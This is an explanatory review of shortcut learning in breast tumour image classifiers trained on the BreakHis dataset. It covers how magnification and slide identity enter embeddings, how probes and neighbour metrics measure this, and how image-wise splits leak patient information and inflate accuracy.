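# Shortcut learning in breast tumour histopathology: how magnification and slide identity enter the features of image classifiers

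## Breast tumour images, classifiers and shortcuts

Histopathology is the study of diseased tissue under the microscope. An X-ray or ultrasound scan can raise a suspicion of breast cancer, but a definitive diagnosis requires a biopsy, the removal of tissue for examination. For more than a decade, researchers have trained computer programs to judge from photographs of the tissue whether a tumour is malignant. Much of that work uses BreakHis, a public set of breast tumour images that Spanhol, Oliveira and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Dataset for Breast Cancer Histopathological Image Classification*.

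These classifiers often score well on held-out test images but worse on images from elsewhere. One cause is shortcut learning, in which a classifier picks up a cue that goes with the diagnosis in its training images but not in clinical use. In tissue images, many of the possible cues come from how the image was made, so it helps to know how breast tissue becomes a digital image.

### From biopsy to image

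In *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide for computer scientists, Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe how laboratories prepare tissue specimens. Technicians soak the specimen in a formaldehyde solution, which halts decay and cross-links the proteins so that the tissue keeps its shape. They remove the water with alcohol and xylene, let paraffin wax soak in, and cast the sample in a block of wax firm enough to cut. They then use a microtome to cut sections 2 to 5 microns thick (a micron, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre), float these on water and mount them on glass slides.

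An unstained tissue section is almost transparent, so laboratories routinely stain it with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the surrounding cytoplasm and protein fibres pink. A thin cover glass goes over the stained section.

Each of these steps leaves traces unrelated to disease. According to *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* (2025), laboratories set their own section thickness, which also varies with the technician's skill and wear on the microtome blade. Thick sections make nuclei overlap. Stain colour varies between and within laboratories, even when machines do the staining. A pathologist who is dissatisfied with a slide can usually request a fresh section from the same block, as Dammak and colleagues point out, but an algorithm has to use the image it is given.

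Laboratories digitise slides with either a slide scanner or a camera on an ordinary microscope. A scanner captures the whole section, and a large sample can produce an image more than 100,000 pixels on each side and a file above 10 gigabytes. A microscope camera is cheaper but records only one field of view at a time, chosen by the operator. About 20% of pathology laboratories have access to a slide scanner, according to *The Cost of Accessibility* (Kather, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Camera images vary more because the operator can change exposure, white balance and lighting between sessions. Scanners lock those settings, but colours still differ between scanner models. In an example from the review *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* (2025), a set of slides came out pink overall on an Aperio scanner and more purple on a Hamamatsu.

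### Magnification and microns per pixel

Magnification is the variable that matters most for BreakHis, and its usual labels are treacherous. The exact measure of scale is microns per pixel, the width of tissue that one pixel covers. For a microscope camera, Kather and colleagues give the formula:

microns per pixel = physical size of a sensor pixel ÷ (objective magnification × relay lens magnification)

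The objective is the lens nearest the slide, and the relay lens sits between the microscope and the camera. With a sensor pixel of 2.4 µm, a 20× objective and a 0.5× relay lens, each pixel covers 0.24 µm of tissue. A different camera on the same microscope gives a different pixel size in tissue, although the operator would call both images "20×". Scanners have the same problem to a lesser degree. Grand Challenge, a site that hosts image analysis competitions, lists two 40× scanners that produce 0.2455 and about 0.227 µm per pixel, and Dammak and colleagues describe a case where the gap is twofold.

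Pathologists examine tissue at several magnifications because different evidence is visible at each. At low power, with a 2× or 4× objective, they look at the architecture, including the border of the lesion, areas of dead tissue and changes in cell density across the section. At 20× or 40×, they look at individual cells, the size and shape of nuclei, and mitoses (dividing cells).

Pathologists grade invasive breast cancer on features that are visible at different magnifications. *Grading of invasive breast carcinoma* describes the standard scheme, which scores tubule formation, variation among nuclei and the number of mitoses from 1 to 3. Healthy breast tissue forms tubules, so a tumour scores 1 if more than 75% of it still does and 3 if less than 10% does. In *Beyond Sulfation* (2026), a study of a protein in breast tumours, the graders judged tubules in a low-power scan, compared nuclei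 with those of benign cells (more than twice the size scored 3), and counted mitoses in the most active area. Grading is a harder task than telling benign from malignant, because it applies to tumours already known to be cancer. But it shows that a photograph at high magnification can leave out the tissue's architecture, while one at low magnification blurs the nuclei.

### From image to embedding to label

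An image classifier of the current kind is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers (weights) a training procedure sets from examples. It works in two stages, which Ezuma and Medaiyese (2026), in *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures*, write out for BreakHis. The encoder f turns the image x into a list of numbers z, the embedding:

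z = f(x)

Their encoder is ResNet-50, a widely used network that its developers first trained on everyday photographs; its embedding has 2,048 numbers. A small classifier g then reduces the embedding to a single score, and the function σ squeezes that score into a probability of malignancy between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(g(z))

Training adjusts the weights so as to shrink a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a malignant image and y = 0 for a benign one, the loss on one image is

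−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

The loss depends only on the image's label and the network's output. If the image is malignant and the network outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Any pattern of pixels that helps to predict the label therefore lowers the loss, whether it is a group of crowded, misshapen nuclei or the tint of one batch of dye.

Whole slides are too big for a network to process at once, so developers cut them into tiles, compute an embedding for each tile, and combine the embeddings into one prediction for the slide or patient. They now often compute the embeddings with a pathology foundation model, a large encoder pretrained on tissue images, usually without diagnoses, and reusable for many tasks. Dammak and colleagues name UNI, Virchow2 and Phikon as examples. In DINOv2, a common pretraining method, the network learns to produce matching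 outputs for several altered crops of one image. Two crops of one tile share its tissue, slide, scanner and whatever part of the staining survives the random colour changes. A foundation model's embeddings can therefore encode all of these, and any classifier built on those embeddings inherits them.

### Shortcuts and acquisition variables

Acquisition variables, such as magnification, slide, scanner and hospital, describe how an image was made rather than the disease it shows. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where the model will be used. An acquisition variable becomes a shortcut only if it correlates with the diagnosis in the training images.

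A well-known medical example of shortcut learning comes from chest X-rays. In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19, often taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed in 2021 that networks trained on such data used differences between the collections, including the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

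In that case, a cue in the image led to a failure in use. Each stage can occur without the next, so it helps to examine them separately. The first question is whether the variable can be recovered from the embedding. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings to predict the variable. The second question is reliance, meaning whether the variable changes the classifier's output. An embedding can contain a lot of information that the final classifier ignores. If g is a weighted sum and gives no weight to the combination of numbers that tracks magnification, then magnification is recoverable but doesn't affect the diagnosis by that route. The third question is whether performance fails on new patients or new equipment. A classifier that relies on a cue can still do well at another hospital if the cue has the same relationship to the diagnosis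 there.

### BreakHis

Between January and December 2014, the P&D Laboratory, a pathology laboratory in the Brazilian state of Paraná, invited every patient referred to it with suspected breast cancer to join a study. The tissue came from surgical biopsies, which remove more tissue than needle biopsies. Technicians cut 3 µm sections and stained them with H&E. Experienced pathologists made each diagnosis, and further tests, such as antibody stains, confirmed it. The study produced 7,909 images from 82 patients, 24 with benign tumours and 58 with malignant ones. Both groups include four subtypes, with very unequal numbers of patients. Ductal carcinoma accounts for 38 of the 58 malignant patients, while one benign subtype has three patients.

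Spanhol and colleagues report that a pathologist found the tumour on the slide, marked out a region of interest, and took enough pictures at 40× to cover it, about 24 per patient. The operator then switched by hand to 100×, took a similar number inside the same region, and repeated this at 200× and 400×. Someone then checked the images and discarded the blurred ones. The team cropped the black borders and a text annotation in the upper left corner from the camera's raw frames, leaving 700 × 460 pixels. This was a useful precaution, given that classifiers have used letters on chest X-rays as shortcuts. The team did not standardise the colours.

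The formula above gives the pixel sizes. The sensor's pixels were 6.5 µm wide and the relay lens magnified 3.3 times, so with a 4× objective each pixel covers 6.5 ÷ (3.3 × 4), or 0.49 µm. The table gives the other pixel sizes and the area of tissue that one image covers at each size.

| Label | Objective | Microns per pixel | Tissue in one image (µm) | Benign images | Malignant images | Malignant share |
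|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 4× | 0.49 | 343 × 225 | 625 | 1,370 | 68.7% |
| 100× | 10× | 0.20 | 140 × 92 | 644 | 1,437 | 69.1% |
| 200× | 20× | 0.10 | 70 × 46 | 623 | 1,390 | 69.1% |
| 400× | 40× | 0.05 | 35 × 23 | 588 | 1,232 | 67.7% |
| All | | | | 2,480 | 5,429 | 68.6% |

A 400× image shows about a hundredth of the tissue in a 40× image. All the 400× images of an average patient, laid side by side, would cover less than a quarter of the tissue in one 40× image.

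The labels in the first column give the magnification seen through the microscope's eyepiece, which is ten times that of the objective. On a slide scanner, "40×" normally refers to the objective, at about 0.25 µm per pixel. The BreakHis images labelled 400× are therefore optically closest to a scanner's 40×, though their pixels are still five times finer. People do confuse the two conventions. The page *BreakHis* in the benchmark documentation of the company kaiko.ai lists the 40× images at 0.25 µm per pixel, about half the true figure. A developer who relied on that page and passed the images to an encoder trained at 0.25 µm per pixel would present nuclei at half the expected width.

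The file names carry most of what is known about each image. UFPR, the Federal University of Paraná, which distributes the set, gives the example SOB_B_TA-14-4659-40-001.png. This is a surgical open biopsy (SOB), benign (B), a tubular adenoma (TA), from 2014, slide 4659, at 40×, image number 1. Researchers therefore get two acquisition variables, magnification and slide identity, for every image without any extra work. The format calls the slide number a slide ID in one line and a patient ID in another, which does little harm, since there is about one slide per patient. (The same web page announces 9,109 images. Its own table adds up to 7,909.)

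The public files also lack the patients' age and background, as *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer* noted in 2026. One laboratory took all the images with one microscope and one camera, so researchers cannot use BreakHis alone to test how a new scanner or hospital affects a classifier. Pathologists chose the fields, mostly ones with a single type of tumour, so a classifier trained on them has a narrower task than a pathologist, who must also find the tumour.

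The last column of the table shows that the malignant share is nearly the same at every magnification, so a classifier given only the magnification would do no better than one that always answered "malignant". Any harm from magnification in BreakHis must therefore come almost entirely from changing how benign and malignant tissue look. Slide identity, by contrast, does reveal the diagnosis. Every slide is either benign or malignant and contributes nearly a hundred images, so a network that can match an image to a slide from its training set has the diagnosis without examining the nuclei. This shortcut fails for a new patient, whose slides are not in the training set.

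## How to measure whether an embedding reveals magnification or slide

Two standard measures can give opposite impressions of the same embeddings. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, used seven encoders to compute embeddings for small patches of tissue from nine prostate slides. A classifier identified a patch's slide from its embedding 81 to 90% of the time, against 11% by guessing. Yet the silhouette score, which measures how tightly each slide's patches cluster, was less than 0.1 out of a maximum of 1, which on its own would suggest that the embeddings hold almost no information about the slide.

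Both figures are correct because they measure different properties of the embeddings. Each measure also has its own value for embeddings that contain no information about magnification or slide, and in BreakHis that value is often not the obvious one.

### Probes

A linear probe gives every possible value c of the variable a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

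p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) ÷ Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j)

Training adjusts only the weights w and b. The probe predicts the value with the highest probability and is judged by its accuracy on images outside its training set.

Random guessing gives 25% for magnification and about 1.2% (1 in 82) for slide. A lazy strategy can beat guessing when some values are commoner than others. In BreakHis, a probe that always answered "100×" would be right for 2,081 of 7,909 images, or 26.3%. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging over the C values instead of over images:

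balanced accuracy = (1 ÷ C) Σ_c (correct answers for value c ÷ images with value c)

The lazy probe gets one magnification entirely right and three entirely wrong, so it drops back to 25%.

There is no settled way to express how far above chance a score is. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, trained a linear probe to match slides to patients. They kept only patients with at least two slides, trained on 70% of the slides and tested on the rest. For one encoder the probe was right 14% of the time, which is 45 times chance. Even a perfect probe for four magnifications would score only four times chance. The ratio (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) is easier to compare across probes because it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe, however many values there are. For the patient probe it is 0.14.

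The result also depends on the kind of probe. A k-nearest-neighbour probe needs no training and predicts by a vote among the k images with the closest embeddings. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compared this method with a linear probe on 2,000 patches from five medical centres. The linear probe identified the centre almost perfectly for most of the ten encoders. The neighbour probe identified it less accurately, and for one encoder it predicted cancer type better than centre. It probably did worse at identifying the centre because it relies on overall distance, to which every number in the embedding contributes, while a linear probe can put nearly all its weight on one faint pattern.

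A small neural network can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can, so when one probe fails to recover an attribute, another might still succeed. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of model to estimate how detectable various attributes were in intensive-care records. The estimates differed between models, and stronger models did not always give higher ones, so the researchers suggest using a few models of varying complexity.

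When there are fewer training images than numbers in the embedding, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. BreakHis, for example, has 1,820 images at 400×, while a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers. High training accuracy is then no evidence that the embedding reveals magnification or slide, and the probe needs a penalty on large weights. Encoders are also harder to compare when their embeddings differ in length, as Phikon's (768 numbers) and Virchow's (2,560) do. Principal component analysis can compress all embeddings to the same length by keeping the directions along which they vary most. This can discard a faint pattern that the probe would have used, so it's worth running the probe with and without compression.

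### Neighbours and distances

The simplest measure without a probe is the fraction of an image's k nearest neighbours that share its magnification or slide, averaged over all n images:

F_k = (1 ÷ nk) Σ_i Σ_j same(i, j)

Here j runs over the k nearest neighbours of image i, and same(i, j) is 1 if the two images have the same value and 0 otherwise. If the embedding held no information about this value, F_k would equal the sum of the squared share of each value, which is 25.1% for magnification in BreakHis.

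De Jong and colleagues use k = 50, as do Ebbert and Della Corte, but this is too large for an audit of BreakHis at one magnification. An average slide has only about 24 images at each magnification, so the same-slide fraction could not exceed about 23 out of 50, however strongly the embedding encoded slide identity. A k of 10 or less avoids that ceiling.

The silhouette score uses distances across whole groups. For each image, a is the average distance to the other images in its group, and b is the average distance to the images of the nearest other group:

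s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The score for the dataset is the average of s, which lies between −1 and 1. *HistoAtlas* (2026), an atlas of tissue measurements across many cancers, uses it to look for hospital effects and flags scores above 0.25 as moderate and above 0.5 as strong. None of the seven encoders in the prostate test would be flagged, because patches from one slide include benign glands and more than one grade of tumour, which makes the average distance within a slide large. But a patch's closest neighbours still come mostly from the same slide, and a classifier can exploit them. Random labels give a score slightly below zero, because b comes from the nearest other group. The score falls further below zero with 82 slides than with four magnifications, because there are more groups from which the nearest is chosen.

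Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, compare all the distances within slides with all the distances between slides, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(between > within) − P(between < within)

The statistic is 1 if every pair from the same slide is closer than every pair from different slides, and 0 if the slide makes no difference. By convention, anything above 0.43 is a large effect, and all six pathology encoders that Mishra and Lotter tested exceeded that for slide. The statistic uses only distances, so it works for embeddings of any length. When Mishra and Lotter applied it to disease, they left out pairs from the same slide. A BreakHis audit needs to do the same, because two images from one slide always share a diagnosis, and including those pairs would make the disease look better separated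 than it is.

### The share of variance

A variable can also be judged by how much of the spread in the embeddings it accounts for. *HistoAtlas* does this one principal component at a time. For component m, the share is

η²_m = variation between group averages ÷ total variation

with variation measured as a sum of squares. The overall figure is the average of these shares, weighted by how much of the total variance each component carries.

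The shares of variance explained by two variables can add up to more than 100%. In the atlas, most hospitals contributed mainly one type of cancer, so the same variation was counted under both hospital and cancer type, and the shares have to be rescaled to sum to 100%. The overlap is more extreme in BreakHis. Each slide has only one diagnosis, so the slide's share is always at least as large as the diagnosis's share, and a finding that slide explains more variance than malignancy would be true of any encoder. Magnification overlaps little with slide, since every slide appears at all four magnifications.

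Random labels don't give a share of zero here either. The expected share is (C − 1) ÷ (n − 1), which is 1.0% for 82 slides and 7,909 images, and 4.5% with only the 400× images. A small share also doesn't rule out recovery, since a linear probe may easily read magnification from a component that carries a thousandth of the variance.

### The robustness index

The measures above take one variable at a time. De Jong and colleagues' original robustness index compares two, disease and medical centre, to see which dominates. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and divides the number with the same disease by the number from the same centre. A value above 1 would mean that disease dominates. Neighbours that share both count in both numbers, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

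Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built a benchmark around the index, which now counts only the neighbours that can tell the two variables apart. SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease from another centre, and OS is the number with another disease from the same centre:

robustness index = Σ SO ÷ Σ (SO + OS)

The index runs from 0, where the centre dominates completely, to 1, where the disease does. Applying it to BreakHis means replacing the centre with magnification. SO then counts images with the same diagnosis at another magnification, and OS counts images with the other diagnosis at the same magnification.

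An embedding with no information would score about 0.80, because a neighbour can come from any of three other magnifications but only one matching magnification, and because 68.6% of images are malignant, which makes same-diagnosis neighbours common by chance. The original ratio would be about 2.3, well above 1. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, the benchmark team subsampled its datasets to balance them. The equivalent in BreakHis is to compare two magnifications at a time, with equal numbers of benign and malignant images at each, which lowers the no-information score to 0.5.

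The index cannot measure slide identity in BreakHis because no slide contains both diagnoses. OS is therefore always zero and the index is always 1, even for an encoder that records only which slide each image came from.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, raise other objections. The index counts neighbours and ignores how close they are. It also skips any image that has no SO or OS neighbour among its k nearest. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node images, that was more than half the images for every encoder, because the nearest neighbours mostly shared both the disease and the centre. Their alternative finds, for each image, the five nearest neighbours of each type, however far away they are, and compares the average distances d:

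margin = (d_OS − d_SO) ÷ (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive margin means that images of the same disease from elsewhere are closer. Every image gets a score, so an auditor can look for groups of images with negative margins even when the typical margin is positive. The margin added little for ranking encoders, though. Across 20 encoders, the ranking by median margin was nearly the reverse of the ranking by how well a nearest-neighbour probe recovered the centre (a rank correlation of −0.94).

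### A published measurement on BreakHis

Nobody seems to have published a linear-probe audit of BreakHis embeddings for both magnification and slide. The closest thing is an appendix to *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024). The study ran BreakHis images through general-purpose encoders, grouped the embeddings with clustering algorithms that used no labels, and checked how well the clusters matched malignancy, tumour type, magnification, tumour type combined with magnification, and slide. The measure was adjusted mutual information:

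AMI = (I − E) ÷ (H − E)

I is the information that the clusters and the variable share, E is the amount that random clusters would share, and H is the average entropy (roughly, the variety) of the two groupings. AMI is 0 for random clusters and 1 for clusters that match the variable exactly.

Clusters from the self-supervised encoders, whose pretraining uses no labels, generally matched both magnification and slide better than clusters from the supervised ones. But the clusters from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, matched magnification worst, and those from MoCo-v3, which learns to match altered copies of an image, matched slide worst. The study suggests that the training method DINO may have done well on this dataset because it compares crops of different sizes, which trains the encoder on features at several scales. This is a guess, since the encoders also differ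 in other ways.

So magnification and slide identity both affect how embeddings cluster, at least in some encoders. The clustering result can't set an upper limit on how well either variable can be recovered, because a probe may easily recover a variable that has no effect on the clusters. BreakHis also contains repeated views of the same tissue, which raise the slide score, and a probe audit has to account for them explicitly.

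Ezuma and Medaiyese try to remove magnification information from their embeddings. During training, they attach a magnification classifier to the encoder and adjust the encoder to make that classifier perform worse. They report diagnostic scores for the resulting model, but not the accuracy of a new magnification probe trained on the finished embeddings. The original classifier's poor performance doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a new probe may still find it.

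### Auditing a BreakHis encoder

To audit an encoder that has never seen BreakHis, a developer can resize all 7,909 images the same way, compute one embedding for each, and read the magnification, slide and diagnosis from the file names. If the encoder did train on BreakHis, the audit should use only patients held out of that training, which changes the chance levels. With 16 held-out slides, for example, a random guess at the slide is correct about 6% of the time.

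To test whether an embedding reveals magnification, the developer divides the patients into five groups with similar proportions of benign and malignant cases, trains a probe on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. All of a patient's images, at every magnification, stay in the same group. If images were divided at random, the probe could learn what slide 4659 looks like at 40× and recognise it in the test set, whereas on an unseen patient it has to rely on what 40× images have in common. The developer sets the penalty on the probe's weights using only patients from the training groups, and reports balanced accuracy alongside the 25% expected by chance with four magnifications. The margin of error comes from resampling patients rather than images, because 24 images of one tumour at one magnification provide far less information than 24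 independent observations.

A split by patient is impossible for the slide probe, because the probe can't identify a slide that was missing from its training. It has to be tested on other images of the same slides, and in BreakHis these often show the same tissue as the training images. Nearly every 400× image shows cells that also appear, smaller, in a 40× image. A figure in *Deep Weakly-Supervised Learning Methods for Classification and Localization in Histology Images* (2019) shows one image at all four magnifications. A probe that matches such pairs has recognised a patch of tissue, which is much easier than recognising a slide from tissue that was not in its training images.

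The file names don't record where on the slide a picture was taken. To find images that show the same tissue, the developer can shrink each closer image to the scale of the 40× images (2.5 times for 100×, 10 times for 400×) and search for it in the 40× images of the same slide. Matching images form a group, which goes entirely into training or entirely into testing. If neighbouring 40× pictures overlap, the groups may merge until one covers the whole slide. In that case, the developer can remove overlapping images and run the probe within one magnification at a time, with perhaps 16 images per slide for training and 8 for testing. That leaves about 1,300 training images, so the penalty on the probe's weights matters.

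The chance level for a slide probe is about 1.2%. The clustering study counts 81 patients where most sources count 82, so it is worth counting the distinct slide numbers in the files. Tumour subtype matters more. If an encoder recorded the eight subtypes perfectly and nothing else, a slide probe could pick the right subtype and then guess among its slides, for a balanced accuracy of 8 ÷ 82, or 9.8%. A score of 8% is therefore far above chance but is not evidence of a slide signature. Testing within one subtype removes this problem. Among the 38 patients with ductal carcinoma, guessing gives 2.6%.

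Even then, the probe can't separate staining from biology, because with one slide per patient, the tumour's distinctive features identify the slide just as the dye does. The developer can estimate how much of the slide signal comes from colour by standardising the stain and repeating the probe. When Mishra and Lotter did this with other tissue, their measure of slide dependence fell by between 5.5% and 20.5%, depending on the encoder.

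**Shuffled labels.** A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the split. The shuffle has to give related images the same label. If every image gets its own random label, near-identical images get unrelated labels, and the probe scores 25% even when the split is faulty. For magnification, the developer should treat each patient's images at one magnification as a block and shuffle the four labels among that patient's four blocks. The probe can then beat 25% by memorising the blocks if the data are split by image, but not if they are split by patient. For slide, the developer assigns random slide labels to whole groups of overlapping images.

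With 82 patients, the shuffled magnification score can vary around 25% with a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points, so the developer needs about a hundred shuffles to see the range. Running the other measures on the same shuffles shows what each gives when the labels are unrelated to the embedding. The table lists the expected values for BreakHis as it stands if labels are assigned to images at random.

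| Measure | Magnification | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, balanced accuracy | 25% | 1.2% |
| Neighbours that share the value | 25.1% | slightly over 1.2% |
| Silhouette score | just below 0 | below 0 |
| Cliff's delta | 0 | 0 |
| Share of variance | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Robustness index | 0.80 | always 1 |

A last control is to run the same probes on much simpler features, such as the average and spread of each colour channel. If a dozen colour statistics identify the slide as accurately as the encoder's 2,048 features do, the slide signature is already obvious in the image's colours, and the encoder has only preserved it.

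Many papers also show a t-SNE plot, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. De Jong and colleagues coloured such plots by medical centre, and for one encoder, Phikon-v2, the centres separated almost perfectly. That is good evidence that the centre can be recovered from the embeddings. It may still be recoverable when the colours are mixed, because a two-dimensional plot can't show a faint pattern that a probe would find in 2,048 dimensions. Distances between clusters mean little, and the plot changes with the t-SNE settings.

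In BreakHis, every slide is either benign or malignant. If an encoder groups images by slide, a plot of its embedding breaks up into dozens of small clusters, each with a single diagnosis. When the points are coloured by diagnosis, the plot appears to separate malignant from benign tumours cleanly, even if the encoder has learned nothing about the difference between them.

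## BreakHis: splitting by image or by patient

A classifier can score well on BreakHis by recognising slides, without using any features of cancer, if its test images come from slides in its training set. An image-wise split assigns each image to training or testing at random, so images from one patient usually end up in both sets. A patient-wise split keeps all of a patient's images in the same set, which is closer to hospital use, where the patients are not in the training data.

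The image-wise split causes data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its score. In BreakHis the leaked information is the diagnosis, because each slide has only one diagnosis.

### Almost every test image has a sibling in training

At 200×, BreakHis has 2,013 images, with 9 to 62 per patient and a median of 21. A test image from the median patient has 20 other images from the same slide, and an image-wise split that puts 80% of the images in training will put about 16 of those 20 there. The chance that none of them are in training is 0.2²⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. Even for the patient with nine images, it is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. So in practice, all of the 400 or so test images share a slide with training images.

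Pooling the four magnifications makes splitting by image more problematic, because an average patient then has 96 images, some of them closer views of the same cells. *Metric Learning in Histopathological Image Classification* (2023) warns of this overlap between magnifications and names several earlier BreakHis methods that overlooked it.

Other medical datasets also have images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines public brain tumour scans, where 233 patients supplied 3,064 image slices. In one widely used collection, 201 test images could be traced to a patient, and 192 of them (95.5%) had another slice from that patient in the training set. Zhang and colleagues check slide benchmarks built on TCGA, a public cancer archive, for the same overlap.

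A classifier doesn't have to recognise every slide to profit. Suppose it recognises the slide for a share r of the test images and copies the diagnosis. For the rest it guesses "malignant" as often as malignant images occur, which is right 57% of the time. Then

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × 0.57

Ebbert and Della Corte's encoders identified the slide for 81 to 90% of their prostate patches. The same rates on BreakHis would give an accuracy of 92 to 96% without using any tumour features, although its 82 slides are harder to tell apart than the nine prostate slides.

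*Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, a 2026 review, lists staining and scanner signatures among the slide-specific features that a model can learn from a leaky split. All BreakHis images come from one microscope and one camera, so a model can't recognise a slide by differences in equipment, but it can still use the depth of the stain, the thickness of the section and the look of the tumour.

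### The same experiment under both splits

Bussola, Marcolini and colleagues (2019), in *Not again! Data Leakage in Digital Pathology*, measured the effect directly. By then, more than 30 papers had used BreakHis, and the team cited six whose results it considered affected by leakage.

The team used only the 200× images and split them into 80% for training and 20% for testing, once by image and once by patient. It started from ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained the whole network further on the training images for 50 passes, with random rotations and flips. It then trained two simple classifiers on the network's embeddings: a fully connected head (a small neural network) and a random forest (many decision trees that vote). To see how stable the scores were, the team also divided the training set into five parts, held out each part in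 turn for validation, and repeated this ten times. These inner splits followed the same rule as the outer one, so the image-wise runs leaked patient information at both levels.

Accuracy flatters a lazy classifier when 69% of the images are malignant, so the team also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and TN be the numbers of malignant and benign images that the classifier gets right, FP the benign images it calls malignant, and FN the malignant images it calls benign. Then

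MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if the predictions are uncorrelated with the true labels, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. A classifier that always predicted "malignant" would have an accuracy of 69% and, by convention, an MCC of 0. A generalised formula covers more than two classes.

The table shows the results for the fully connected head. The team ran two tasks on BreakHis, classifying tumours as benign or malignant and classifying them into eight subtypes. They also ran two tasks on other tissue, detecting heart failure in heart muscle and classifying 11 tissue types from GTEx, a collection of slides from many organs.

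| Task | Validation MCC, image-wise | Validation MCC, patient-wise | Test accuracy, image-wise | Test accuracy, patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakHis, two classes | 0.989 | 0.695 | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| BreakHis, eight classes | 0.945 | 0.561 | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Heart failure | 0.959 | 0.852 | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| GTEx, 11 tissue types | 0.999 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Splitting by patient instead of by image lowered two-class test accuracy from 99.4% to 92.4%, which is a more than twelvefold rise in the error rate. The patient-wise test result comes from a single set of only about 16 patients, so the validation accuracy, averaged over 50 splits, deserves more weight. It fell further, from 99.5% to 87.0%.

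The eight-class accuracy of 64.4% is much worse, and it is modest given that a classifier that always answered "ductal carcinoma" would be right for 44.5% of the 200× images. The paper's abstract says that splitting by image inflates accuracy by up to 41%. This is apparently the relative difference between the eight-class validation accuracies, which were 95.9% when split by image and 67.9% when split by patient.

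Part of the reason is that some subtypes have few patients. *ResViT-GANNet* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists four patients with adenosis and five with lobular carcinoma, against 38 with ductal carcinoma. In a patient-wise split, a network may have to learn to identify adenosis from three patients and recognise it in a fourth. An image-wise split hides this scarcity because the network only has to recognise adenosis in new images from the same four patients.

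Combining a patient's images into one score doesn't remove the leak. Bussola and colleagues also computed the share of each patient's images that the classifier got right, averaged over patients. With two classes, this average was 99.7% in the image-wise test and 88.5% in the patient-wise test. A paper can report "patient-level accuracy" from an image-wise split, so the term doesn't show that the data were split by patient.

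Patient-wise scores can also improve with different pretraining. When Bussola and colleagues pretrained the network on GTEx as well as on photographs, still splitting the data by patient, the two-class validation MCC rose from 0.695 to 0.864. The eight-class MCC rose only from 0.561 to 0.573, which is consistent with the shortage of patients. However, they also list an earlier result by Alom and colleagues, a patient-wise accuracy of 97.3% for both BreakHis tasks. The eight-class model from Bussola's group scored far lower, and the only explanation they offer is that protocols differ between papers.

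The same pattern appeared in a 2024 master's thesis, in which a student retested published BreakHis classifiers with no patient's images in both the training and test sets. One classifier that had consistently reached 93% accuracy dropped to 79%, about ten points better than always answering "malignant". Stronger data augmentation, a different output layer and a different image normalisation method raised its accuracy to 89%.

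### Shuffled diagnoses

A lower score on new patients doesn't prove that the image-wise classifier had been recognising slides, because the two test sets contain different images and a patient-wise training set covers fewer tumours. Bussola and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which a classifier could succeed only by recognising the patient.

The team shuffled the diagnoses among the patients, giving all of a patient's images the same new label. A woman with a fibroadenoma, for example, might have all her images labelled "malignant". After the shuffle, the appearance of nuclei and tubules no longer predicted the label across patients. The team then ran the image-wise and patient-wise protocols as before, in five trials. As in the probe audit, a classifier tested on a sound split should score at chance, here an MCC of about 0.

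| Task | Shuffled-label MCC, image-wise | Shuffled-label MCC, patient-wise |
|---|---|---|
| BreakHis, two classes | 0.354 | −0.065 |
| BreakHis, eight classes | 0.234 | 0.013 |
| Heart failure | 0.107 | 0.004 |

The image-wise score was 0.354 (95% interval 0.319 to 0.392), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The patient-wise score was −0.065 (95% interval −0.131 to 0.001). Slightly negative scores are common in cross-validation with few patients, because holding out patients with one label leaves the other label overrepresented in training.

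The classifier had learned each patient's meaningless label and applied it to that patient's other images. This answers two of the three questions about slide identity under the image-wise split, since it shows that the network can recover slide identity and that the classifier will use it when nothing better is available.

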